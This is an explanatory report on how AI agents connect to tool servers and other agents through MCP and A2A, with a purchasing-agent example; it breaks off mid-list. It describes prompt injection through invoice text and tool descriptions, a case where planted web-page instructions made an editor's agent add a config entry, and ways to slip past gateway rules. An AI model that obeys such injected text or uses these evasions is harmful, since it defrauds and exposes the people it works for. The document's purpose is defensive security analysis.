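# Agent systems spread across servers and networks: how tools and agents are connected, and what this does to safety

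## How agents reach tools and other agents over a network

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, to complete a task. In the simplest design, the same program contains the code that carries out those actions. In a growing number of systems, that code runs on separate servers, which may belong to other companies, and the agent may also hand parts of its task to other companies' agents. Two open protocols (published rules for how programs exchange messages) are now common ways to make these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024, links agents to tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, links agents to one another.

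A company might use an agent for its purchasing. When an invoice arrives, the agent reads it through a server run by an outside document-processing firm. It then asks the supplier's agent to confirm the order and, if the answer is yes, calls a payment tool. This process is hard to judge because three organisations take part in each payment, and the company controls only one of them.

### The tool-call loop

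A language model by itself produces text. It cannot open a file or move money. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of unapproved agents on office computers, locate the step from chatbot to agent in a control loop: software parses the model's output into actions, tools execute the actions, and the results go back to the model. The application that runs this loop is the host. It holds the user's session and decides which tool calls go out. In the purchasing case, one pass through the loop looks like this:

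1. The host assembles the model's input: the company's standing instructions, an employee's request to pay the invoices due this week, and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema stating what arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request instead of prose, for instance `{"name": "read_invoice", "arguments": {"invoice_id": "2291"}}`.
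3. The host parses the request and checks it against whatever rules its operator has set. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks a person.
4. The host adds the result (the supplier's name, the total, an account number) to the model's input and runs the model again.

The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary answer or the host stops it. Every pass adds to the model's context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at one time.

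The model's request in step 2 is only a proposal. Nothing happens in the outside world until conventional code runs in step 3, and that code can apply a spending limit the same way every time. In step 4, however, the model receives the tool's result as text, and unless the host gives it another source to compare, it cannot independently check whether invoice 2291 really carries that account number.

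### From built-in functions to tool servers

When the functions are built into the host, the host's developer has written them or at least chosen and shipped them. This can take a lot of work. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) calculates that connecting ten AI applications to a hundred tools could require 1,000 separate integrations. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements the rules once, for a total of 110 implementations.

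The Model Context Protocol (MCP) moves a function out of the host and into a tool server, a separate program that offers functions an agent can call. David Soria Parra proposed an open protocol to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and the two spent some months building it (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). The original design was for a single AI application communicating with a process on the same machine (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*). Support for remote servers, along with rules for authorising access to them, came in March 2025. The July 2026 version made every request self-contained, so that any of a provider's machines can answer it.

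The protocol's designers gave the host most of the responsibility for safety. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host opens a separate connection to each server, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. One design principle in the official documentation is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The document-processing firm should therefore never learn what the purchasing agent sends to the payment tool.

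This isolation is incomplete, however, because the model receives what all the servers return. Text from the invoice server is in the context window when the model writes its payment request, so that text can influence the request even though the two servers are not connected.

These problems can arise at trust boundaries, the points where data or instructions pass between components that different parties control or that have different permissions. The link to the document firm is a trust boundary because another company runs the far end. The link to the payment tool is also one, even if the company runs that tool itself, because the tool can move money and the invoice reader cannot. Physical distance is not a reliable sign of where the boundaries are. Canale and Soulis point out that a local MCP server runs with the permissions of the user's own account, so a stranger's code on the company's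 laptop may have more power than a stranger's server far away.

### Agents that call agents

The purchasing agent calls tools and also acts as a coordinator, which means it splits the job into parts and delegates them. One part goes to the supplier's agent. This is a remote agent because it runs on someone else's system, and the purchasing company cannot see its internal steps.

In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) explain what A2A adds to MCP. An MCP tool has a described input and output, whereas a remote agent can negotiate what the request covers, keep a task open for days, ask for more information halfway through and choose how to do the work. In their example, a restaurant manager's agent orders an ingredient that has run out, and the supplier's agent proposes a substitute. The supplier could have offered a plain "confirm order" function instead of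 an agent. A2A supports such exchanges with a published description of each agent, called the agent card, and with tasks that both sides can follow by an identifier.

Jones and Blount count it as a strength that the client needs no access to the remote agent's implementation, and this does help software from different companies work together. It also makes things harder for the person who must answer for the payment, because the client receives the word "confirmed" without the reasoning or records behind it.

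Standards for messages between agents are much older than language models. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) of the early 1990s, and later the Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), gave each message a declared type, such as a question, a request or a statement of fact, and typically put its content in a formal language that a conventional program could parse. A2A messages also have structured fields, but their content is often ordinary prose read by a language model, which makes the agents more adaptable but also easier to mislead.

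The line between a tool server and an agent has lately become less clear. Anthropic announced in *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (24 November 2026) that servers can supply "skills", written guidance for multi-step work, alongside their tools, and can take on long-running jobs. Claude can then work with a server "more like it works with another agent". Skills also update with the server, so a provider can change the guidance that reaches the model without the customer installing anything. Anyone assessing such a system will learn little from the protocol's name, and more from who runs the remote server or agent, what it can see and what actions it can trigger.

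### Who governs the protocols, and how widely people use them

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. MCP joined when the Agentic AI Foundation started in December 2025. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025), and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026, and the protocol joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). By then the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

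Shared ownership protects a builder against one vendor changing the rules to suit itself, but it isn't evidence that a particular server or agent behaves well.

Adoption of MCP has been very fast by every available measure. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, against more than 90 million in November 2025. Total downloads have passed 5 billion. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so these figures are a poor guide to the number of users. *The Complete Guide* counts 64,935 servers in the official registry, a directory of available tool servers, on 15 November 2026, of which 16,264 had first appeared in October. Tool calls are a better sign of real use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls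 over MCP from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, but it doesn't give the number of calls in either month.

More than 150 organisations back A2A, though backing is a weaker measure of adoption than traffic. The Agentic AI Foundation's examples of real deployments include Huawei, which uses A2A between the assistant built into its operating system and the agents inside individual apps.

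The best evidence on what these connected agents do comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Fourteen human validators each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage over the 16 months. (The institute's shorter summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting share as 24%.) Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer.

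Stein measured usage by downloads and had download data for only 3,854 of the servers. A download records an installation, but not how often an agent then calls the tool. The method also counts one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Its most serious limitation for studying networks is that it leaves out remotely hosted servers, which nobody has to download. Stein suggests that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The direction of the trend is believable, and the rise was even steeper among servers from registered companies, where the share went from 21% to 71%. However, the exact percentages are a weak guide to what agents do in daily business.

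Stein counted 47 public servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

### Why text from outside is risky

Most software keeps instructions separate from data. A well-built database program fixes the command in advance and passes in the customer's name as a value, so text entered as a name cannot run as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the text of the invoice all reach it as one sequence in its context window. Developers label the parts and train models to give the operator's words more weight than a tool's output, but this learned tendency can fail.

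Prompt injection exploits that weakness through text from an outside source that a model treats as instructions. Suppose the notes field of an invoice contains a sentence telling whoever processes it that the supplier's bank details have changed. A clerk would know to check the claim and might recognize a familiar fraud, but a model may copy the new account number into its payment request. The attacker can do this without breaking into the host or the invoice server, and the server may have read the document correctly. Canale and Soulis cite benchmarks in which agents with tools followed injected instructions in a substantial share of cases.

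Every remote component adds a place where manipulative instructions can enter, such as an invoice, a supplier's reply or a tool's description. An attack through a tool's description is called tool poisoning. Whether the instructions cause harm depends on what else the agent can do. Stein notes that access to the open web and other general-purpose tools makes an agent more likely to encounter them, but the agent can act on them only if it has a tool to act with. An agent that only reads invoices can be misled into giving a wrong answer, while a purchasing agent that reads strangers' documents and pays bills could also be misled into making a payment.

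### Four properties to follow

Whether such a system is safe to run depends largely on four properties.

*Control* is the ability of the people responsible for a system to decide which actions it may take and to stop it. The company has a good deal of control over the payment call because its own host sends the call. It has little control over the supplier's agent, because it can stop sending it requests but can't make it stop running.

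*Auditability* is the ability to reconstruct what happened, on whose authority, and based on what information. If the company pays a false invoice, its host can have a record of every call it sent and every answer it received. Events inside the document firm's server and the supplier's agent are recorded only in other people's logs, if at all.

*Failure propagation* is the spread of a fault beyond the component where it began. A misplaced decimal point at the invoice server puts a wrong figure in the model's context, which then leads to a wrong payment. Injected instructions spread the same way. An outage can also spread if the agent pays despite a missing confirmation.

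*Trust in remote components* is the company's reliance on servers and agents that it cannot inspect, and its evidence for relying on them. Some of that evidence is technical, such as a digital signature on an agent card, which lets a client verify that nobody has altered the published description. The client cannot tell from the signature whether the supplier's agent looked up the order before it replied.

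## Deciding what runs locally, remotely or on a shared platform

A company that builds a purchasing agent has to decide where each capability will run, which largely determines who can change the code and who holds the passwords. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a guide whose editors work at NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google, lists three things to find out about any tool server: where its code comes from, where it runs and what it can reach. These vary independently, so the company's own code can run on a rented machine, for example.

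There are five main placements. The first is a function inside the host, which is part of the application. The second is a local subprocess, a separate program that the host starts on the same machine. MCP usually connects the host and subprocess through stdio ("standard input and output"), the text channels that an operating system gives every program. The third is a self-hosted remote server, which runs on a machine the company controls and answers over the network. The fourth is a shared platform, where a provider runs one server for many customers, or "tenants". The fifth is a remote agent, such as the supplier's.

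In the table, "credentials" means the keys and passwords for whatever lies behind the tool, such as a bank account.

| Placement | Who can change the code | Who holds the credentials | What the host can log | What fails together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function inside the host | The host's developer, through a new release | The host | The call, the result and any internal step the developer chooses to record | The whole application |
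| Local subprocess | The package's publisher, through updates, and anyone who can edit files on the machine | The subprocess, which can often read the user's other credentials too | The call and the answer | Everything under that user's account |
| Self-hosted remote server | The company's operators, and the publishers of any packages they install | The server; the host needs only a token for the server | The call and the answer, which the company can match with the server's own log | Every agent in the company that uses the server |
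| Server on a shared platform | The provider, at any time, with nothing for the customer to install | The provider, for many customers at once | The call and the answer | All the provider's customers |
| Remote agent | Its operator, who can also change its model and instructions | Its operator; the caller holds only a token for submitting tasks | The request, any status messages and the final answer | Every task that needs the agent, plus services behind it that the caller cannot see |

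### Placing each part of a purchase

The purchasing agent needs a check that an invoice matches the purchase order and stays under the spending limit. This check should run inside the host because it is a few lines of conventional code, it needs no credentials, and the company can record every comparison. If the check ran on another company's server, that company could change the limit.

There is good reason to run a tool locally if it opens scanned invoices stored on an employee's laptop. The company can run it under a restricted account that can read only one folder and has no network access.

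The payment tool is better placed on a remote server owned by the company. The bank credential then stays on one machine, and the laptop holds only a token for requesting payments. Someone who takes over the laptop can request payments until the company revokes the token, but cannot copy the bank credential. The payment server can also block payments to any account that isn't on the company's list of suppliers, regardless of the model's output. However, a fault in this server stops every payment. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that servers which collect credentials for several services become valuable targets, so this one should hold only the bank credential.

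The document-processing firm runs a shared platform. If the firm also sells its software for installation, the company could keep its invoices in-house, but it would then have to maintain the software. If the company uses the platform, it should connect to the firm's own server rather than a third party's server that passes requests on. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the same advice for GitHub, the code-hosting service. In either case, the account number comes back as text, and the host should check it against the company's own supplier records.

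The company cannot choose where the supplier's agent runs, because the order is in the supplier's system. But the company can decide what a confirmation can trigger. If a payment also requires a matching purchase order and a known account number, a false confirmation cannot cause a payment by itself.

### Why local is not automatically safer

When a tool runs locally, the data can stay on the machine, and the tool doesn't depend on an outside provider's network. But the Coalition for Secure AI points out that an all-local system is only as secure as the machine it runs on, and an ordinary laptop is exposed to malware, theft and bad software packages.

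Suppose the document firm offers the same invoice reader in two forms. One runs on the firm's server and receives only the invoices the host sends. The other runs on an employee's laptop with the employee's permissions, so it can also read saved passwords and the salary spreadsheet unless the operating system prevents it. If an attacker slips malicious code into an update, either version can leak invoices and return false figures, but the local one can also give the attacker the employee's whole account.

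MCP's maintainers do not promise to prevent this. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, a malicious local server can already execute any code because someone ran it. The policy describes the stdio transport as "not a sandbox", meaning that it does not confine the program at the other end. Anyone who wants local servers to have fewer rights than the user needs separate controls. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a sandbox for this purpose and cautions against relying on containers, which package a program with its files, as a strong security boundary.

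Local servers can also be reachable from outside. Some use web connections instead of stdio, and the Coalition for Secure AI reports that these commonly accept connections from other machines on the network. Even a server that accepts only local connections may be open to DNS rebinding, an attack in which a malicious website changes the address behind its own name so that the visitor's browser sends the site's requests to a program on the visitor's machine. Stdio avoids that problem because it uses no network connection, and the coalition strongly recommends it for local servers, but it does not control which program the host starts.

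### The dispute over MCP's local transport

That question became a public dispute in April 2026, when the security company OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a report on what it considers a critical flaw in MCP.

To use a local server, the host reads a configuration entry that names a program and its arguments. Many developers build on MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), code libraries that start the program without checking what it is and then try to open an MCP conversation with it. If the program isn't an MCP server, the host gets an error, but by then the program has already run. OX Security found the same behaviour in every programming language it examined.

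The danger depends on who can write the configuration entry. A user who names a program on their own laptop could have started it anyway. But if a web application lets visitors add a tool server through a form, they can run programs on the application's machine with the application's rights. The researchers first noticed this in GPT Researcher, an AI research tool, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*.

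OX then found the same weakness in other products, including some whose developers had taken precautions:

- LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, let anyone who could reach it add a local server without logging in. OX found 915 copies on Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet.
- Letta, a platform for building agents, showed only remote connection types on its settings page. Its server still accepted a local one when the researchers altered the request.
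- Flowise, another tool for building agents, allowed only certain programs and stripped out special characters. The researchers got past this in one step, because one of the allowed programs could itself start others.
- Windsurf, a code editor, let its AI agent edit the configuration file. Instructions planted in a web page caused the agent to add an entry, which then ran without any further action by the user.

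One of OX's summaries says that Cursor, another code editor, had the same "zero-click" weakness. OX Security's more detailed *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* uses that term only for Windsurf, because the other editors prompted the user to approve at least one change.

OX ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to developers. These led to at least ten entries rated high or critical in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

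#### How many systems were exposed

OX's headline estimates are much less direct: more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

The middle figure is a count of 7,374 servers found through Shodan, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing security product. The post also lists 73 million downloads of MCP's Python SDK, and 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, two packages that build on it. These add up to 152 million, which is probably the source of the headline figure of 150 million. However, OX Security attributes that figure to the SDKs for four programming languages, so the two accounts disagree about which downloads were counted. Neither total measures how many systems are exposed, because repeated downloads inflate both.

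The figure of 200,000 is an extrapolation from the servers on public addresses, according to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. It multiplies their count by about 27, and OX's announcement doesn't explain why. Also, a server that uses stdio is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence its configuration. The successful attacks on live platforms are good evidence that developers keep making this mistake, but the 200,000 figure is closer to a guess.

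#### Who should fix it

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin. Anthropic replied that starting a program is an explicit part of how stdio servers work, and that "this design does represent a secure default". The developers of LangChain and FastMCP, two libraries that behave the same way, gave similar answers. LangChain's developers said that an application's author must check any input from untrusted sources.

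These replies rest on a sound argument. A local transport has to start a program, and a general-purpose library cannot distinguish the program a user wants from the one an attacker wants. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports the view of another security firm, ARMO, that stdio is no more dangerous than installing a software package, which also means running a stranger's code. The design can also be used safely. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that OX, which succeeded elsewhere, failed against GitHub's installation.

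ITPro quotes a different statement, in which Anthropic rejects the report because the user must approve a change to a file. This seems to refer to coding assistants, where the user does see such a request. It doesn't address the LangFlow case, where the attacker adds the entry.

OX's case is mainly about scale. Its researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them cannot be expected to find the same trap separately, whereas one change to the official SDKs would protect everyone who builds on them. OX proposed four changes:

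1. Start only programs described in a manifest, a fixed list prepared in advance, instead of accepting any command.
2. Block high-risk programs by default.
3. Require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before a command can include outside input.
4. Have the directories that distribute servers demand a security manifest signed by a verified developer.

Anthropic declined to change the design but updated its security policy to recommend caution with stdio. OX regards this as shifting the burden to developers.

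OX has the stronger argument about defaults. Separate teams made the same error, and Flowise's developers made a version of it even after they recognised the risk. A "dangerous mode" setting would take little work to add and would alert the developer of a web application to what the form exposes. But the Flowise case also reveals a weakness in one of OX's remedies, a list of permitted programs inside the SDK. The list would have the same gap if one of those programs could start others. A list of complete commands, with their arguments, would close it. However it was changed, the SDK could not determine whether the person filling in a form is a trusted administrator or a stranger. Only the application's developer knows that, so some responsibility stays with the developer under any design.

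The purchasing company can protect itself without waiting for the two sides to agree. Only administrators should be able to add local servers, and the host should start only complete commands from a fixed list. The part of the application that receives requests has to enforce these rules, because hiding the option on the settings page did not protect Letta. The agent should not have permission to edit the configuration file.

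A sandbox limits the damage if these measures fail. Some vendors rejected OX's reports, saying their sandboxes keep attackers away from other users' data. OX accepts this but says an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

### Sharing a server with other customers

When a company moves a tool to a provider's platform, the tool's code no longer runs on the company's machines, but the company's data sits next to other customers' data. The provider's software has to keep each customer's data separate. In May 2025 a flaw in this separation at Asana, which makes project-management software, let data cross between organisations. The Coalition for Secure AI says up to 1,000 enterprises were affected.

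A similar flaw at the document firm could expose the company's invoices to a competitor. It could also put another customer's invoice into the purchasing agent's context window, and the call and its response would look normal in the host's log. The host would catch the error only by checking the invoice against the company's own records, such as its purchase orders.

Special hardware can reduce how much a customer has to take on trust. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that shields running code and data from other software on the machine and from the machine's operator. With remote attestation, a client can check which code is running there before it sends anything. The purchasing company could then detect if the document firm had replaced its server program. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that attestation would not reveal a bug in the approved program,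 so a flaw in how that program separates customers could remain.

### How concentrated remote servers are

Many providers may in turn depend on the same network company. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to measure this from outside, using a sample of 179 listed remote servers. The sample included all 29 remote servers Sohail found in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial platform that both lists and hosts servers. To avoid looking only at popular servers, Sohail took 50 from the top of Smithery's usage ranking, 50 from rank 201 onward and 50 from rank 1,001 onward.

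Only 76 of the 179 servers accepted a connection within five seconds (20 from the official registry and 56 from Smithery). A directory listing is therefore weak evidence that a server works.

Sohail then looked up which network each of the 76 addresses belonged to. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, had 65 of them, or 85.5%. Three other networks had three servers each, and two had one each. The study summarises this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is. To calculate it, one squares each provider's share and adds the results:

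(65/76)² + 3 × (3/76)² + 2 × (1/76)² = 4,254/5,776 ≈ 0.736

The formula printed in the paper includes one three-server network too many, but its result is correct. The index is 1 when one provider has everything and 0.5 when two providers each have half. Sohail uses 0.25 as the threshold for a highly concentrated market. A value of 0.736 is equivalent to about 1.4 providers of equal size.

The number depends heavily on the sample. All 56 reachable Smithery servers used the same Smithery web domain, so they mostly reflect one company's choice of network. If all of them were on Cloudflare, as the shared domain suggests, only 9 of the 20 servers from the official registry were. The index for those 20 alone would be 0.275, just above the threshold. Cloudflare also relays traffic for websites that run on other companies' machines, so an address on its network does not prove that the tool's code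 runs there. An outage at Cloudflare could still cut off all 65 servers.

The date of the measurement is also doubtful. Sohail gives it as June 2025 but cites the study's scanning software as a 2026 release. The protocol version the paper discusses also dates from June 2025, so Sohail may have confused the two dates. Whatever the date, the official registry has since grown to tens of thousands of servers of all kinds, so the study describes a much smaller ecosystem than today's.

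Two servers from different companies may still depend on the same network or hosting platform. If the purchasing company wants a backup for the document firm, it should check which network and platform each candidate uses.

### When login keeps inspectors out

Sohail also tried to examine the tools on each server. Of the 76 that were reachable, 63 required a login before listing their tools, seven listed them to anyone and six failed during the connection. On Smithery, 53 of 56 servers required a login, compared with 10 of 20 from the official registry. Smithery places a gateway with its own login system in front of every server it hosts, which probably explains most of the difference. Sohail cautions that developers who choose Smithery may also be more careful about access than others.

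Requiring login is good practice because it keeps strangers from using the tools, but it also keeps outside researchers from checking the tool descriptions for tool poisoning. Sohail calls this the "Security-Observability Tradeoff". An automated scanner could examine only the seven open servers, and it rated all seven safe.

That result is very weak evidence about the rest. Even if the seven were a random sample and a third of all servers had poisoned descriptions, all seven would come back clean about 6% of the time. Sohail had also hoped to train a program to predict the scanner's results from public catalogue information, but this was impossible without unsafe examples to learn from.

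The conflict is less severe for a paying customer. Once the purchasing company has an account with the document firm, it can log in, list the tools and scan their descriptions before any agent uses them. Sohail therefore advises gateway operators to obtain credentials before assessing the server. Requiring a login still prevents independent inspection on behalf of people who have no account yet, and any comparison of what different customers receive.

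Sohail proposes a public transparency log to restore some of that. The model is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. It would work roughly as follows:

1. When a provider deploys a server, it submits the names, descriptions and input formats of its tools to the log.
2. The log adds them as a new entry. Nobody can alter or delete earlier entries without detection, because the log publishes a signed fingerprint that depends on all of them.
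3. When a customer's gateway logs in to the server, it receives a fingerprint of the current tool descriptions and compares it with the logged version.
4. If they differ, the gateway can refuse the connection.

Researchers could then read and scan the descriptions without an account, and a provider could not quietly show one version to inspectors and another to a particular customer. Sohail also suggests registries publish the fingerprint, a link to the latest scan and its date, so customers can check them before connecting.

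Sohail has not tested these design ideas. Providers would have to make their tool descriptions public, which some may resist. The log would also cover only what a server declares about its tools, so the fingerprints would still match if the document firm left every description unchanged but started keeping copies of its customers' invoices.

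## Connecting a tool server, message by message

Once the company has chosen the document firm's server, the agent's host must find out what the server offers and then call it. Under the version of MCP released on 28 July 2026, looking up invoice 2291 takes at most three requests: an optional one asking what the server supports, one for its list of tools, and the call itself. The host sends each request as a JSON-RPC message, a small JSON object that names a method and its parameters. Over a network, the message is the body of an ordinary web request. The web request also has headers, short labelled lines above the body that machines along the route can read without parsing the body.

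One of those machines may be a gateway, which a company routes its agents' calls through so that it can check, limit and log them. The host, the gateway and the server have different information, so a check that is easy in one place may be impossible in another. The specification separates what software "must" do from what it "should" do, and some important checks are only recommendations.

### Discovery and the tool list

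The host can start by calling `server/discover`, which returns the server's name and the protocol versions and features it supports. Servers must offer this method, but hosts may skip it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each server's operator chooses its name, and two operators can choose the same one. The host should therefore identify the document firm by the web address in the host's configuration.

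Next, the host sends `tools/list`. A shortened reply might look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [{
    "name": "read_invoice",
    "description": "Returns an invoice's supplier, total and account number",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "invoice_id": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["invoice_id"]
    }
  }],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
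  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list of tools to depend on the caller's permissions, but not on the connection or on earlier requests. If the server follows this rule, a scanner that logs in with the agent's permissions should get the same list as the agent. The list can still change over time, and its tool descriptions can contain malicious instructions.

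The host needs to make some checks before the model reads anything. A server can attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, but the host must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server. If two servers offer a tool called `search`, the host should add a prefix to the names so that the model's choice is unambiguous. A gateway can also remove tools that the company has not approved.

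The last two fields control caching. Here `ttlMs` lets the host reuse the list for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines this as a hint, because the server may change its tools sooner. If the firm withdraws `read_invoice` from an account, the agent may keep proposing it for several minutes, so the server has to refuse the call.

#### A cached answer for the wrong user

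The `cacheScope` field determines who may share a stored answer. A gateway may give a "public" answer to any user, even if the original request required a login. It must keep "private" answers separate for each access token, the credential that identifies the caller and its permissions.

Suppose the firm's server shows an `approve_invoice` tool only to managers, but its developer marks the tool list as public. The firm's gateway could store a manager's list and give it to every agent. If an ordinary agent then tries to approve an invoice, the server can still refuse, because servers must enforce access separately from `cacheScope`.

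The same mistake is more serious with `resources/read`, the method for fetching documents. The gateway could answer a second user's request with the first user's invoice, and the server could not refuse because the request would never reach it. A cautious gateway operator can treat every answer to a logged-in caller as private, which adds some traffic.

Safe defaults help here. The Model Context Protocol proposal for caching treated a missing scope as public, but the final version requires one. By default, the official Python SDK marks every answer as private and immediately out of date, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. Public caching is reasonable when every caller gets the same answer, and the database company pgEdge gives this reason for using it on its own server.

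### The model's choice and the call

With the tool list in its context, the model proposes calling `read_invoice` for invoice 2291. The call has not crossed the network yet, so at this point only the host can check that the tool is on the list, that the arguments fit the schema and that company rules allow the call. The specification also recommends showing the arguments to the user, because a manipulated model could put confidential data in them.

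The host then sends the request below. The notes after the arrows are not part of the message.

```text
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN       <- who is calling
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28         <- which rules apply
Mcp-Method: tools/call                   <- the kind of request
Mcp-Name: read_invoice                   <- the tool

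{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",                <- must match Mcp-Method
  "params": {
    "name": "read_invoice",              <- must match Mcp-Name
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "2291" },
    "_meta": {                           <- replaces the old handshake
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "PurchasingHost", "version": "1.0.0" },
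      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":
        { "elicitation": {} }            <- host can question the user
    }
  }
}
```

The method and tool name appear in both the headers and the body so that a gateway can act on the headers alone. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that before this version, a gateway had to parse the body to learn whether a request listed tools or called one. Now the company can use a header rule to allow `read_invoice` and block everything else.

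Servers can ask for other arguments to appear in the headers. The company's payment server could mark its `amount_cents` argument this way, and the gateway could then refuse any payment over the limit. Marked arguments can't be decimal numbers, so the amount has to be in whole cents. Developers should not mark passwords or personal data, because every intermediary can read the headers.

#### Headers that disagree with the body

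A request could have `read_invoice` in its header and `delete_invoice` in its body. A gateway that reads only the header would let it through, and the server would then delete the invoice. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires the server to compare the two and reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020.

Prompt injection alone should not produce such a request, because the host's software copies the tool name from the body into the header. The danger comes from a faulty or hostile client that holds a valid token.

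The gateway depends on the server to make this comparison, and servers built for older versions of MCP aren't required to. pgEdge's server accepts both old and new requests but checks the headers only on new ones. A gateway that enforces rules through these headers should therefore reject any request whose version header is missing or too old. The official SDKs support the July version, but Flavio notes in *Stateless MCP* that older clients and servers can stay on earlier ones, so both kinds of request will remain in use for some time.

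Clients can write a tool name in Base64, which represents any text in plain characters, and the server decodes it before comparing. A gateway that blocks `delete_invoice` by looking for those exact letters could miss the encoded form. The gateway must decode the name before checking it, and a list of permitted tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones.

### The result

The server replies with text for the model and, optionally, structured data with separate fields for the supplier, total and account number. If the tool has declared an output schema, the server must follow it and the host should validate the reply against it. Validation can confirm that the total is a number, but not that it is correct. A text field can pass validation and still contain an injected instruction.

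After these checks, the host adds the result to the model's context. It should also add a tool's error messages, so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. Outside text from the document firm can therefore reach the model through error messages too, so a gateway or host that scans results should also scan error messages.

If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the host has to send the request again with a new identifier. Resending is harmless if the request only reads an invoice, but if it makes a payment, the server may already have moved the money. So the payment server should record which invoices it has paid and refuse to pay one twice.

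### Handles instead of sessions

Until July 2026, a connection to a tool server began with a handshake, in which the two sides agreed on a protocol version and told each other what they could do. The server could then issue a session ID for the host to attach to every later request. The handshake was required but the session ID was optional, according to Vaswani (2026) in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*. Sessions were awkward for large providers, who had to send each customer back to the same machine or give all their machines a shared store of sessions. Self-contained requests need neither arrangement.

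Some tasks still need the server to remember something between calls. Suppose the document firm lets customers group invoices into batches. The tool `create_batch` returns an identifier such as `bat_9k2x`, and the model passes it back as an argument when it calls `add_invoice`. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed this replacement for sessions and calls the identifier a handle, which the protocol treats as an ordinary string.

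If the server accepts a handle from anyone who sends it, anyone who learns the handle can open the batch. Handles are easier to learn than session IDs because they are part of the agent's conversation. Backslash Security warns that a copy of a handle could end up in a support ticket or a shared transcript. An attacker could also plant a handle, for example in an invoice, with instructions for the model to add the company's documents to the attacker's batch.

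The specification recommends treating a handle as "a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call whether the caller has permission to use that batch. This check stops both attacks, because the outsider's token doesn't give access to the company's batch, nor the company's token to the attacker's. It doesn't stop injected text from making the agent use the wrong one of the company's own batches.

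Only the server can make this check reliably, since the host and gateway normally have no record of who owns each batch. But the advice is in a non-binding part of the specification, so a server can skip the check and still comply. A server without a login cannot check ownership, so it should make its handles random and limit their lifetime. Even with a login, the developer has to decide when a handle expires, because there is no longer a session that could trigger the clean-up when it ends, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out.

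### When the server needs more information

Suppose invoice 2291 shows a total of 480 but no currency. Under earlier versions, the server could send its own question to the host while the original call stayed open, as Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes. The July version replaces this with a multi round-trip request, in which the server ends the call with a question and the host makes the call again with the answer:

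1. The host calls `read_invoice` with request identifier 7.
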